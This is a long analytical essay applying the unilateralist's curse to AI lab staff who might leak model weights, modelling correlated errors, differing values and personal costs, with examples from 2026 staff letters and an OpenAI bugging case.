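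The bigger gap is that none of these surveys asked about a leak or a disruption. Nobody has measured the true value of any such act, or how widely employees' estimates of it would vary. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine even the odds of extinction, which are only one part of the calculation. Small changes in these unknowns can change the result greatly. In the first table, when a thousand people face an initiative worth −3, the chance that somebody acts is 74%. If their errors were 25% smaller, the initiative would belong in the −4 row and the chance would be 3%. If their errors were 50% larger, it would belong in the −2 row and somebody would almost certainly act. The tables show how the risk responds to the number of people and the shape of their errors, but no single cell is an estimate of the chance of a leak at a real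 company.

### Fewer people and fewer occasions

A company has little control over the true value of a leak, but it can decide how many people could carry one out. With normally distributed errors and a leak with a true value of −3, cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 lowers the risk that someone leaks from 74% to 24% (author's own calculation).

The same cut does much less for milder harms. At −2, two hundred people still have a 99% chance of including someone who acts, and the company would have to cut the number to about 30 to make the odds even. At −4, the cut reduces the risk by four fifths, but only from 3% to 0.6%. With heavy tails, the cut is less effective at −3, where the risk falls only from 99.9% to 75%, but far more valuable at −4, where it falls from 95% to 46% (author's own calculations). These heavy-tailed figures suggest that a security team could be making a serious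 mistake if it believes extreme errors are rare and so sees little point in restricting access further to guard against the worst acts.

Repeated chances to act raise the risk in the same way as extra people. Bostrom and colleagues note that if these situations keep recurring, too many harmful initiatives are likely to go ahead. Suppose 100 people face a new decision every month, each about an initiative worth −3, and judge each initiative afresh. The chance that somebody wrongly acts is 13% in any one month but 80% over a year, the same as if 1,200 people decided once (author's own calculation).

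This holds only if people's errors are new each time. Arbuzov separates the bias that a judge brings to every case from the noise that varies between occasions. If the engineer's error is a fixed bias, such as a belief that secrecy is always dangerous, she will misjudge the same leak in the same way every month, and a year of opportunities carries no more risk than the first month. If her estimate changes with the latest test result or a conversation over lunch, each month gives her another chance to be badly wrong. Most people are probably somewhere in between, so the figure for the 100 people would lie between 13% and 80%.

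## Do staff make independent errors?

The 74% chance that somebody in a group of a thousand goes ahead with an initiative worth −3 depends on each person making independent errors. That is unlikely at an AI company. Employees study the same test results, listen to the same talks and passed similar interviews, so if one misjudges a leak, others will probably misjudge it in the same direction. These shared errors make the unilateralist's curse weaker than in the earlier tables, but they also mean that the engineer can learn less from her colleagues' agreement.

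### Why colleagues get the same things wrong

Much of what staff know about their newest model comes from one set of evaluations and incident reports. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) examines how shared evidence affects a group's verdict. Its jurors differ only in how they read the evidence: one takes the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, another as a sign of guilt. Adding jurors brings the majority closer to the best possible reading, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene. If the evidence misleads even an ideal reader one time in ten, an enormous jury will still be wrong one time in ten (author's own illustration). A badly designed safety test could mislead a whole lab in the same way.

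Dramatic events also influence many people at once. Fortune (2026) reported in September that recent incidents had spooked many researchers inside the labs, and Axios described a debate within OpenAI over how far and how fast the race could safely go. This alarm would be a shared error only if it were unwarranted.

Staff also often hear the same interpretation of events. Fortune (2026) describes a biweekly meeting at which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document about subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. A large fraction of the company attends. According to Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly*, he also writes long posts on the company's messaging system, and employees reply at similar length.

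Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to quantify a leader's influence. In the model, each person copies the leader's yes-or-no verdict with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgment, and the leader is exactly as reliable as everyone else. Karge proves that the correlation between two people's votes is π², which is the probability that both copy the leader. If staff took the chief executive's view half the time, their votes would correlate at 0.25. For a correlation of 0.5, they would have to take it about 71% of the time.

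Hiring brings similar people together. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic workers to build safeguards into their systems. Departures then remove some of those who disagree most. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Amodei cites distrust and dishonesty as his reasons for leaving OpenAI. An Anthropic researcher with a strong dissenting view also resigned in September 2026, with a public warning.

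People who leave one lab often join or found another, and this sorting can make views more alike within each company and more different between companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures on the letter about pacing AI development, lists 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Based on the LinkedIn headcounts, Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign (author's own calculation). Some of that gap may come from what each employer tolerates, so it is only weak evidence about what staff believe.

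### A shared part and a private part

A standard way to model overlapping errors splits each person's error in two:

error = √rho × M + √(1 − rho) × e.

M is the part of the error that everyone shares, and e is the part that differs from person to person. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Rho, the correlation, is the share of the variance that comes from M, and the square roots keep each person's total error at a standard deviation of 1 whatever rho is. Statisticians call this a one-factor model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses it for every rule that requires a given number of approvals. The most permissive of these rules, which requires only one approval, has the same form as the unilateralist's curse.

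Once M is fixed, the remaining errors are independent and the earlier reasoning applies. The chance that all N people hold back is

F((−V* − √rho × M) / √(1 − rho))^N,

and averaging this over all values of M gives the chance that nobody acts. The table shows the chance that somebody does (author's own calculations).

| Correlation (rho) | 5 people, true value −1 | 1,000 people, true value −3 |
|---|---|---|
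| 0 | 58% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |

When the correlation between people's errors is 1, the whole group behaves like one person. As the correlation rises towards 1, the risk falls much more steeply for a thousand people than for five, because the larger group's risk came from having so many separate chances for someone to be badly wrong.

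The 17% in the middle of the table averages very different situations. If M is 0, the chance that any of the thousand acts is only about 1%. If M is 1, so that everyone leans towards the leak by about 0.7 on the scale of the initiative's value, the chance is 45%. If M is 2, someone is almost certain to act. M exceeds 1 about one time in six. So the company is usually safe, but occasionally a large part of its staff makes the same error.

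On average, 1.35 people in a thousand make the mistake, whatever the correlation (rho) between their errors. With independent errors, about three groups in four contain somebody who wrongly favours the initiative, usually just one or two people. When rho is 0.9, only one group in fifty does, but those groups contain about 70 such people on average (author's own calculation), so talking one of them out of it would achieve very little.

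A single correlation also leaves out how people come to agree. In Karge's model, a correlation of 0.5 means that about 29% of a thousand people are thinking for themselves at any time. Those people alone create a 33% chance that somebody wrongly acts on an initiative worth −3, about twice the figure in the table (author's own calculation). Contractors, former employees and staff at rival labs don't attend the same meetings, so a few outsiders can preserve much of the curse even if everyone inside the company thinks alike.

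### What correlation does to a vote

One remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is a majority vote among the people able to act, but they expect it to reduce the group's bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent. In the one-factor model, private errors cancel out in a large group, so the median estimate is close to V* + √rho × M. For an initiative worth −1, a majority is therefore wrong whenever √rho × M is greater than 1, which has probability 1 − F(1/√rho). Li and Hai give a more general form of this formula. The next table compares the vote with lone action (author's own calculations).

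| Correlation (rho) | At least one of 1,000 wrongly acts | A majority of a large group is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | almost never |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Adding more voters does not lower the 8%, but a group whose errors correlate at 0.5 still does much better by voting than by letting any one member decide. Voting loses its whole advantage only when everyone makes the same error, and in that case there is no unilateralist's curse either.

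The standard work on correlated votes is Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1992). According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha found conditions on voters' average competence and overall dependence under which a majority still does better than the average voter. He also found that negative dependence between groups can make a majority more accurate, even if some voters are poorly informed, because one group's mistakes offset the other's. A vote that included people who distrust secrecy and people who distrust openness might benefit in this way. Free speech is relevant because it can keep correlations low, according to Dietrich and List's survey of earlier work.

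A small correlation between people's errors removes most of the accuracy a group gains from having many judges, but leaves much of the danger that someone will act when they shouldn't. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth no more than about ten independent ones. The same holds when people average their estimates. But if each of those thousand people can act alone on an initiative worth −3, they are about as dangerous as nearly 600 independent people (author's own calculation).

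Correlated errors also weaken the argument that the engineer should learn from her colleagues' restraint. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) simulated panels whose members are each right 70% of the time. All 14 members of a panel are wrong about once in 20 million cases if they err independently, and about once in 66 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous panel of 14 is wrong about once in 140,000 cases with independent errors and about once in 14 with a correlation of 0.5 (author's own calculation). Fourteen colleagues who have all considered a leak and rejected it are still good evidence against it, but much weaker evidence than fourteen people whose errors are independent.

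Correlation also makes a group more likely to miss a good initiative. For five people and an initiative worth +1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that all of them wrongly hold back from about 0.01% to 1.5% (author's own calculation). If a company is hiding something the public ought to know, a staff of like-minded people is less likely to include someone who thinks the public should know it.

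### Discussion can pool evidence or spread one opinion

Staff still have good reason to talk to each other. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) studies ideally rational people who each start with a separate piece of evidence and talk until they agree on a probability. It proves that they agree on the same probability each would have reached with all the evidence. When the pieces of evidence depend on each other, agreement no longer guarantees that a large group gets close to the truth.

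The five engineers from the earlier example wrongly go ahead with a leak worth −1 in 1.3% of cases if they pool independent estimates, and in 15.9% if they all adopt the view in a single memo. In both cases they end up with the same estimate and therefore the same error, so their errors have a correlation of 1. An outsider who saw only that the five agreed couldn't tell whether they had pooled their estimates or adopted the memo's view.

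Lab discussions of the distant effects of AI are at particular risk of the second outcome. The blog post *A potential problem with group epistemics* advises some scepticism towards beliefs that form in groups where raw evidence is scarce relative to discussion of it, and its deliberately chosen example is a claim about artificial general intelligence. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* similarly argues that if 90% of a population take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement counts for little more than the guru's own view. The commenter advises forming views independently but drawing on many people's views when choosing important actions.

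### When one person has seen more

In the one-factor model, everyone's errors have the same typical size. But an engineer who has read the logs of a serious incident may know far more than her colleagues. If her typical error is half theirs, her chance of wrongly favouring an initiative worth −1 falls from 15.9% to 2.3% (author's own calculation). Treating her judgement as one more draw from the same distribution would give it too little weight, and the silence of people who never saw the logs should count for little against it.

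The engineer can seldom be sure, though, that her colleagues haven't seen the same logs. Companies restrict access to sensitive material, and those who have access may not be free to discuss the material. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that more than 560 employees warned that harmful uses of their technology under classified contracts could happen without their knowledge. Under such a contract, a few people could know something decisive and be unable to find out who else does. If others did see the logs and held back, they read the evidence differently, and the engineer is in the same position as Dietrich and List's jurors, who all share the same evidence. It is also easy to believe that one has special information, so that belief alone is a poor reason to ignore everyone else.

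### When people decide one after another

In Bostrom and colleagues' formula, each person decides without seeing what the others do. In practice, people often decide at different times, and early decisions can influence later ones. Mossel and colleagues describe the best-known result, the information cascade. When people choose one at a time after seeing earlier choices, almost everyone can end up making the same wrong choice, however large the group is.

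Suppose people in a line choose between two options in turn, each seeing the earlier choices and holding a private hint that is right 70% of the time. If the first two choose the same option, the third should follow them even if her own hint disagrees, since it is two hints against one. Everyone after her should do the same, so later hints have no effect. If the first two disagree, the next two start afresh. The group ends up in a cascade on the wrong option about 16% of the time, however long the line is (author's own illustration). A secret majority vote among the same people would almost always be right if there were enough of them.

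Once someone leaks a model's weights, others have little reason to leak them again, but the leak may still influence decisions about the next model or at another lab. Staff would probably overestimate how strongly it suggests that leaking is a good idea. Among a thousand people with independent errors, we would expect about one leak even if the true value of leaking were −3. Colleagues also hear about the person who leaked but hardly ever about those who considered it and decided against it.

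A public letter spreads information about colleagues' views more widely, and one letter in 2026 did so deliberately. Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for permission for those uses. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter that accused the government of trying to divide the labs. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes its stated purpose, which was to "create shared understanding and solidarity". The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously.

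By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. The total later came close to a thousand. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees had earlier written to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, after he voiced support for Anthropic's position. People who signed near the end knew that hundreds of colleagues already had, so their signatures can't count as independent judgments.

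It is hard to tell how much of the growth in signatures was imitation. While the count was rising, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which alarmed many engineers and could have persuaded them to sign regardless of who else had signed. Many may have already agreed with the letter but waited for others to sign first. Signing a letter is also much less drastic than leaking. Still, an engineer considering drastic action can learn much more about her colleagues' concerns from such a letter than from their silence. It could encourage her, or it could show her that even the people who share her fears are choosing lawful means.

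### How to measure the correlation

A one-off staff survey can't be used to estimate rho. It shows how much employees' answers differ from each other, but any error they share shifts every answer by the same amount and so doesn't change the spread. The same problem limits what the surveys of AI researchers can show about the size of their errors.

A company that overlooks shared error can seriously underestimate the risk. Suppose it finds that its staff's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and treats that as the whole error. For a thousand people and an initiative worth −4, it would put the chance of a wrongful act at 3%. If the staff also share a hidden error with the same standard deviation, the correlation between their errors (rho) is 0.5 and the true chance is 24% (author's own calculation). The earlier tables in which correlation lowers the risk hold each person's total error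 fixed. A shared error added to the visible disagreement can instead raise the risk, and usually does for the most harmful acts.

Repeated anonymous surveys would do better if they included questions whose answers are later known. A company could ask staff every few months how the next model will score on a given safety test, or how many security incidents of a certain kind will occur. Once the answers are known, it can calculate each person's error. The average error on each question estimates the shared part, and each person's distance from that average estimates the private part. If the averages vary from question to question about as much as individuals vary around them, rho is roughly 0.5. Surveying staff before and after a big internal talk would also help. If answers move closer together without becoming more accurate, the talk has probably added to the shared error.

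For yes-or-no questions, Sasahara and colleagues suggest checking for correlated errors by measuring how often a panel splits, with at least two members on each side. Fourteen independent members who are each right 70% of the time should split on 95% of questions. In their simulations, a correlation of 0.5 reduced this to 63%. Easy questions also produce fewer splits, so a company would have to account for difficulty before attributing a low split rate to correlation.

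Li and Hai did this kind of measurement on AI models, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks with known answers. The estimated correlation had a median of 1.00 between repeated runs of the same model and averaged about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. A thousand agents that are copies of one model should therefore probably count as close to one actor.

There is much less evidence about human staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based an important judgment about what its Opus 4.6 model could do mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. A single survey of that size can't separate the errors employees share from the errors each makes independently. Asking staff directly about leaks would also be difficult. If only a dozen people have access to the weights, a promise of anonymity won't reassure many of them,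 and nobody can check their answers against the true value of a leak that never happened. The best a company could do is measure how correlated its staff's errors are on questions about safety tests and incidents, and assume that their errors about a leak are correlated to a similar degree.

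## Do staff disagree about facts or about values?

People can only be in error about a question that has a right answer. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the question of whether to act has a right answer only because everyone shares the same values. If two engineers have different values, a leak can be good by one's standards and bad by the other's, so there is no single V* for either of them to be wrong about. A company could therefore misread the engineer's case even if it measured its staff's errors perfectly.

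Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values can look the same from outside. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and Bostrom and colleagues write that some vetoes presumably come from national interests and others from different estimates of the common good. A government's stated reasons don't settle which kind of veto it cast. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution against Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. An employee who leaks a model will probably also say, and may well believe, that the leak was for everyone's benefit.

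### A formula with room for values

One more term is enough to allow for different values:

estimate = V* + b + e.

V* now means the initiative's value by the group's average standards (any vote also raises the question of whose standards should count). The new term, b, is how far one person's standards depart from that average, and e is the person's error. By the engineer's own standards, the leak's true value is V* + b. She acts when V* + b + e is above zero, so she may act because she overestimates the leak's value or because her values are unusual, and usually both contribute.

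The table shows five people considering a leak worth −1 by the group's average standards. Errors again have a standard deviation of 1, and values are normally distributed and independent of the errors (author's own calculations).

| Standard deviation of values | At least one of five acts | Average error of the person with the highest estimate | Average value difference of that person |
|---|---|---|---|
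| 0 | 58% | 1.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.52 | 2.08 |

When staff differ more in their values, the person most in favour of the leak is less mistaken, but the leak is more likely to go ahead. If s is the standard deviation of values divided by that of errors, values account on average for s²/(s² + 1) of that person's distance above V*. This share is half when values vary as much as errors, and four fifths when they vary twice as much.

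Now suppose that the five people forecast perfectly and differ only in their values, with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that somebody acts is still 58%, as in the original example, but nobody has made a mistake, so more evidence wouldn't lower that chance.

Even when people aren't all deciding by the common good, leaks still happen too often by the group's average standards. If those standards matter at all, a commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes too far in arguing that we can then no longer say lone action happens more often than it should. But a leak that is bad by those standards no longer implies that the leaker got the facts wrong.

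### What colleagues' views still tell her

Suppose the engineer estimates the value of a leak at +1, learns that her four colleagues' estimates average −1, and has no other information about its value. If all five share the same values, she should average the five estimates, which gives −0.6, and not leak.

If values vary as much as errors, and she doesn't know how unusual hers are, her colleagues' average is a poorer guide to what the leak is worth by her standards. Each colleague's estimate has a variance of 1 from error and 1 from values, so the average of four has a variance of 2/4, or 0.5. Her own unknown distance from the group's standards adds another 1, which makes 1.5. Her own estimate has a variance of only 1. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

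(1 − 1/1.5) / (1 + 1/1.5) = 0.2.

She should therefore still think the leak slightly good by her own standards (author's own calculation). Even thousands of colleagues with the same average of −1 could lower her estimate only to 0.

The best estimate by the group's average standards is −0.6 in both cases. If everyone shares the same values, showing the engineer her colleagues' estimates is enough to stop her from leaking, but if values differ, she can take full account of those estimates and leak anyway. Her colleagues then have more reason to want a check that doesn't depend on persuading her, such as the rule in Anthropic's security plans that more than one person must authorise access to weights.

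None of this makes a leak easier for her to justify. She would be choosing an outcome for people who, as far as she can tell, understand the facts as well as she does and don't want it.

### Three employees judge the same release

Suppose three colleagues can each release the same model's weights. One worries mainly about safety, one believes powerful technology should be open to everybody, and one is a nationalist. They agree about what a release would do. Harm from misuse and accidents would count as −1, the benefit of wider access as +1, and the loss of some of their country's lead over its rivals as −1. Weighted equally, these effects total −1. But each colleague gives double weight to the effect they care about most and half weight to the other two (author's own illustration).

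| Employee | Misuse and accidents | Wider access | Lost national lead | Total | Chance of favouring release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 2.3% |
| Believer in open release | −0.5 | +2 | −0.5 | +1 | 84% |
| Nationalist | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −2 | 2.3% |

The last column allows for the usual errors, with a standard deviation of 1. At least one of the three goes ahead 85% of the time, compared with 40% for three people who all weight the effects equally. When a release happens, the believer in open release is nearly always responsible and, by their own standards, has made no mistake.

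A headcount can therefore be a poor guide to the risk. Adding ten more safety-minded employees to the three raises the chance of a release only from 85% to 88%, while adding one more believer in open release instead raises it to 98% (author's own calculation). For other actions, such as disrupting a training run, the safety-minded employees would be the most likely to act.

New facts also affect the three differently. The companies that called open-weight models essential to American leadership presumably expect openness to strengthen the country's position. If an American nationalist came to agree, and counted the effect on the national lead as +1 instead of −1, their total would rise from −2 to +2. The safety-minded employee's total would rise only from −2 to −1. An employee loyal to a rival country would already count America's lost lead as a gain, so two nationalists with identical forecasts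 can reach opposite conclusions.

Real people's views are less clear-cut than this, but such differences exist within a single company. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief scientist signed the letter on pacing AI development the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs' talk of doom. Zuckerberg told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values".

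### What staff signed in July 2026

That letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the best public evidence of what lab staff think. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

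*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by thezvi, includes Andrew Trask's count from 28 July, the day the letter came out.

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because they are based on the LinkedIn headcounts. If Anthropic had about 4,500 employees at the time, its share was about 12% (author's own calculation). Google DeepMind's share may be too high because the Google signatories included at least one person from Google's cloud business.

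The other 90% of Anthropic's staff didn't necessarily disagree with the letter. It had 1,134 signatories when akrolsmir copied the list that day, and thezvi counted 1,224 soon afterwards. The 90 people who signed in between probably hadn't changed their minds. Some employees may not have heard of the letter in time, and thezvi's impression is that the signature drive focused on senior people. Others may have thought the letter too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, accused it of "softpedaling" the danger. Employees who agreed with him might have refused to sign, as might those who thought the danger was imaginary.

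Signing is also weak evidence of shared values. Seventy signatories left comments, and their reasons vary widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. They seem to disagree about how dangerous the current pace is, which is a question of fact.

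Other comments seem to reflect differences in values more than facts. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its edge in AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, objects that many slowdown proposals would put control of AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI is deeply wary of how any government might use AI. All three signed the same request, but they might well have disagreed if asked whether to publish a model's weights.

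But even these comments could rest on forecasts rather than values. Moore might want an American lead for its own sake, or because he expects it to make everyone safer. The seventy commenters are also only 6% of the signatories, who were a small minority of staff. The letter shows that well over a thousand people at frontier companies wanted preparations for a slowdown, but it can't show how much their values differ or what they think about drastic action.

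### Shares, careers and other motives

Staff also have personal interests. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, so someone who damages the company with a leak may lose money on those shares as well as a salary and a career. These interests mostly discourage disclosure. In the formula, they lower a person's estimate of the disclosure's value without changing its value to anyone else.

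Suppose five people know something that the public ought to hear, and disclosing it has a true value of +1. If they considered only the common good, all five would stay silent in about one in ten thousand cases. If worry about shares, salary and career lowered each person's estimate by 2, all five would stay silent 42% of the time. The same worry would reduce the chance that somebody leaks harmful information, with a true value of −1, from 58% to 0.7% (author's own calculations).

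Self-interest also makes silence much less informative. Suppose the engineer knows only that the true value is either +1 or −1, and that four colleagues have considered a disclosure and kept quiet. If they have no personal stake and their errors are independent, their silence multiplies the odds in favour of −1 by about 790. If self-interest lowers each estimate by 2, their silence only doubles those odds (author's own calculation). The forum commenter makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers. Many of the people who chose not to leak them had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed, so their restraint was poor evidence that a leak would be wrong.

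Of the letter's 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, and many of those worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, both of which had endorsed it. They may have had reasons unrelated to their employers, such as avoiding online abuse. But if nearly a quarter of signatories withheld their names from a mild request, staff with less welcome opinions are probably even more careful about voicing them.

Self-interest can also lead staff to speak up. The Next Web notes that critics see safety letters from large labs as attempts to keep smaller competitors out, though nobody has proved that motive here. An employee with shares in a leading lab could sincerely fear a race and also profit from rules that slow its rivals.

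Some insiders may act for reasons that have nothing to do with the common good. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports OpenAI's allegation that a former employee took files about an unreleased product and gave the information to Apple. If OpenAI is right, an insider made an unauthorised disclosure that the unilateralist's curse doesn't explain.

In other cases the motive is unknown. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recorder hidden in a conference room, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described an effort to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology, but the criminal complaint doesn't explain why he might have wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no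 indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

He has pleaded not guilty, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese news report. Prosecutors had raised the possibility that he was working for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November, a judge granted him $1 million bail and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors say nobody should assume that their investigation is over. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Until a court has heard the evidence, it would be wrong to count this case as either spying or an act of conscience.

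### Would the disagreement survive a shared forecast?

The engineer can test whether she and a colleague disagree about facts or values. Each writes down how likely a serious attack would be if the weights became public, who would benefit from access, and how quickly rival developers would catch up. Then they swap forecasts, and each judges the release as if the other's forecast were correct.

Suppose the engineer rates the release at +1 and her colleague rates it at −2. If she would rate it at −1 using her colleague's forecast, then two of the three points between them come from disagreement about facts and one from disagreement about values (author's own illustration). More importantly, she would no longer favour the release. Her decision depends on a forecast that could be wrong, so her colleagues' forecasts are evidence she should take seriously, and the argument behind the unilateralist's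 curse applies to her.

The believer in open release from the earlier table, by contrast, would stop favouring the release only if they came to expect at least three times as much harm from misuse and accidents as they do now (author's own calculation). If no colleague's forecast is that bad, they and their colleagues would still disagree after swapping forecasts. The believer then has little reason to suspect a mistake, though the others have good reason to want a say in the decision.

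The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how a disagreement can be about facts. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 he realised a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively. He changed course each time his forecast changed, but by the time he left, he could not undo his part in starting the British project.

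The swap can mislead if the forecasts leave something out. If Moore and a colleague disagreed only about what China would do with a lead in AI, and neither wrote that down, their disagreement would look like one about values. It would help to ask Moore whether he would still want an American lead if he expected a Chinese one to be equally safe for everybody. Values can also bias forecasts, since someone who loves openness may find it easy to believe that misuse will be rare. The swap partly avoids this problem, because each person says what they would do on the other's forecast, not why they believe their own.

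The engineer can do all this without mentioning a leak. She can ask colleagues whether a company should publish a model's weights, an ordinary policy question they can debate openly, and learn most of what she needs to know from their answers. If she can't ask even that, she can write down the most pessimistic forecast a well-informed colleague might give and decide honestly whether she would still go ahead.

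## What deters people, and how often anyone has acted

Even if the engineer has swapped forecasts with her colleagues and still thinks a leak would do good, she may hold back because she could lose her job and shares and face a lawsuit or prison. These consequences can come quickly. After OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room, it dismissed the engineer it suspected, and ABC News reports that the FBI arrested him nine days after the discovery.

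The earlier example of five people who worried about their shares and careers used a personal cost of 2. To see how other costs change the formula of Bostrom and colleagues, let c be the personal cost of acting, in the same units as the initiative's value. A person now acts only if V* + d is above c, so the chance that somebody acts is

P = 1 − F(c − V*)^N.

The table shows how often somebody carries out a good initiative (worth +1) and a harmful one (worth −1), assuming errors are independent and normally distributed (author's own calculations).

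| Personal cost (c) | 5 people, value +1 | 5 people, value −1 | 1,000 people, value +1 | 1,000 people, value −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 97% | 11% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.7% | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.02% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 74% | 0.03% |

With a cost of 3, someone in a group of a thousand nearly always carries out the good initiative, and the harmful one goes ahead only 3% of the time. In a group of five, the same cost means that someone carries out the good initiative only 11% of the time, and a cost of 1 would work much better. In a group of fifty, perhaps about as many people as can access a company's weights, the good initiative goes ahead 68% of the time and the harmful one 0.2% of the time at a cost of 3.

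The same penalties can therefore cancel the curse when most of the staff know a fact, but deter people far too much when only five know it. This matters because a company that wants to hide a serious incident will probably try to limit knowledge of it to a handful of people.

Some people also have less to lose than others. If ten of the thousand have nothing to lose, perhaps because they are rich or about to leave the industry, the chance that somebody carries out the harmful initiative rises from 3% to 83%. Heavy-tailed errors have a similar effect. With the Student's t distribution used earlier, if everyone faces a personal loss of 3 for acting, the chance that someone carries out the harmful initiative is 95% in a group of a thousand, while the chance that someone carries out the good one is only about 10% in a group of five (author's own calculations).

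Deterrence may also work least well on the people with the most extreme views. Suppose an engineer believes that a leak would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, she would expect it to save 8,000 lives on average. Even if she valued her own life as much as those of a thousand strangers, that benefit would far outweigh her time in prison (author's own illustration). Most people don't reason like this, and fear of prison probably stops many who think they should act. But a company can't assume that a penalty large enough to deter an ordinary employee will stop one who thinks everybody's life is at stake.

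### When everyone hopes a colleague will do it

If the engineer's colleagues also want the leak to happen, each would prefer that somebody else go to prison for it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described this situation as a game. Everybody gains b if at least one person volunteers and nothing if nobody does. Each volunteer loses c, which is less than b.

A person who volunteers is certain to end up with b − c. A person who waits gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 people volunteers. If each volunteers with probability p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour, volunteering and waiting have to pay equally well, which means that

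(1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b.

The chance that at least one person in the whole group volunteers is then

1 − (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the cost is half the benefit. Someone alone would always volunteer, since nobody else could do it. With two people, the chance that anyone volunteers is 75%. It is 65% with three people and 58% with five, and it approaches 50% as the group gets very large. So adding people makes it less likely that anyone acts, the opposite of what happens under the unilateralist's curse. (With five people, each volunteers 15.9% of the time. Both this and the 58% match the figures in the original example of the curse, but that is a coincidence.)

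The two results differ because Diekmann's players all agree that the act is worthwhile but want to avoid the personal sacrifice it requires, while the people in Bostrom and colleagues' model disagree about its value and sacrifice nothing by acting. Lab staff probably disagree about the value of acting and also want to avoid the sacrifice. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) offers a way to combine the two ideas. In its model, only some people value the outcome enough to make the sacrifice. Everyone knows what share of people that is, but not who they are.

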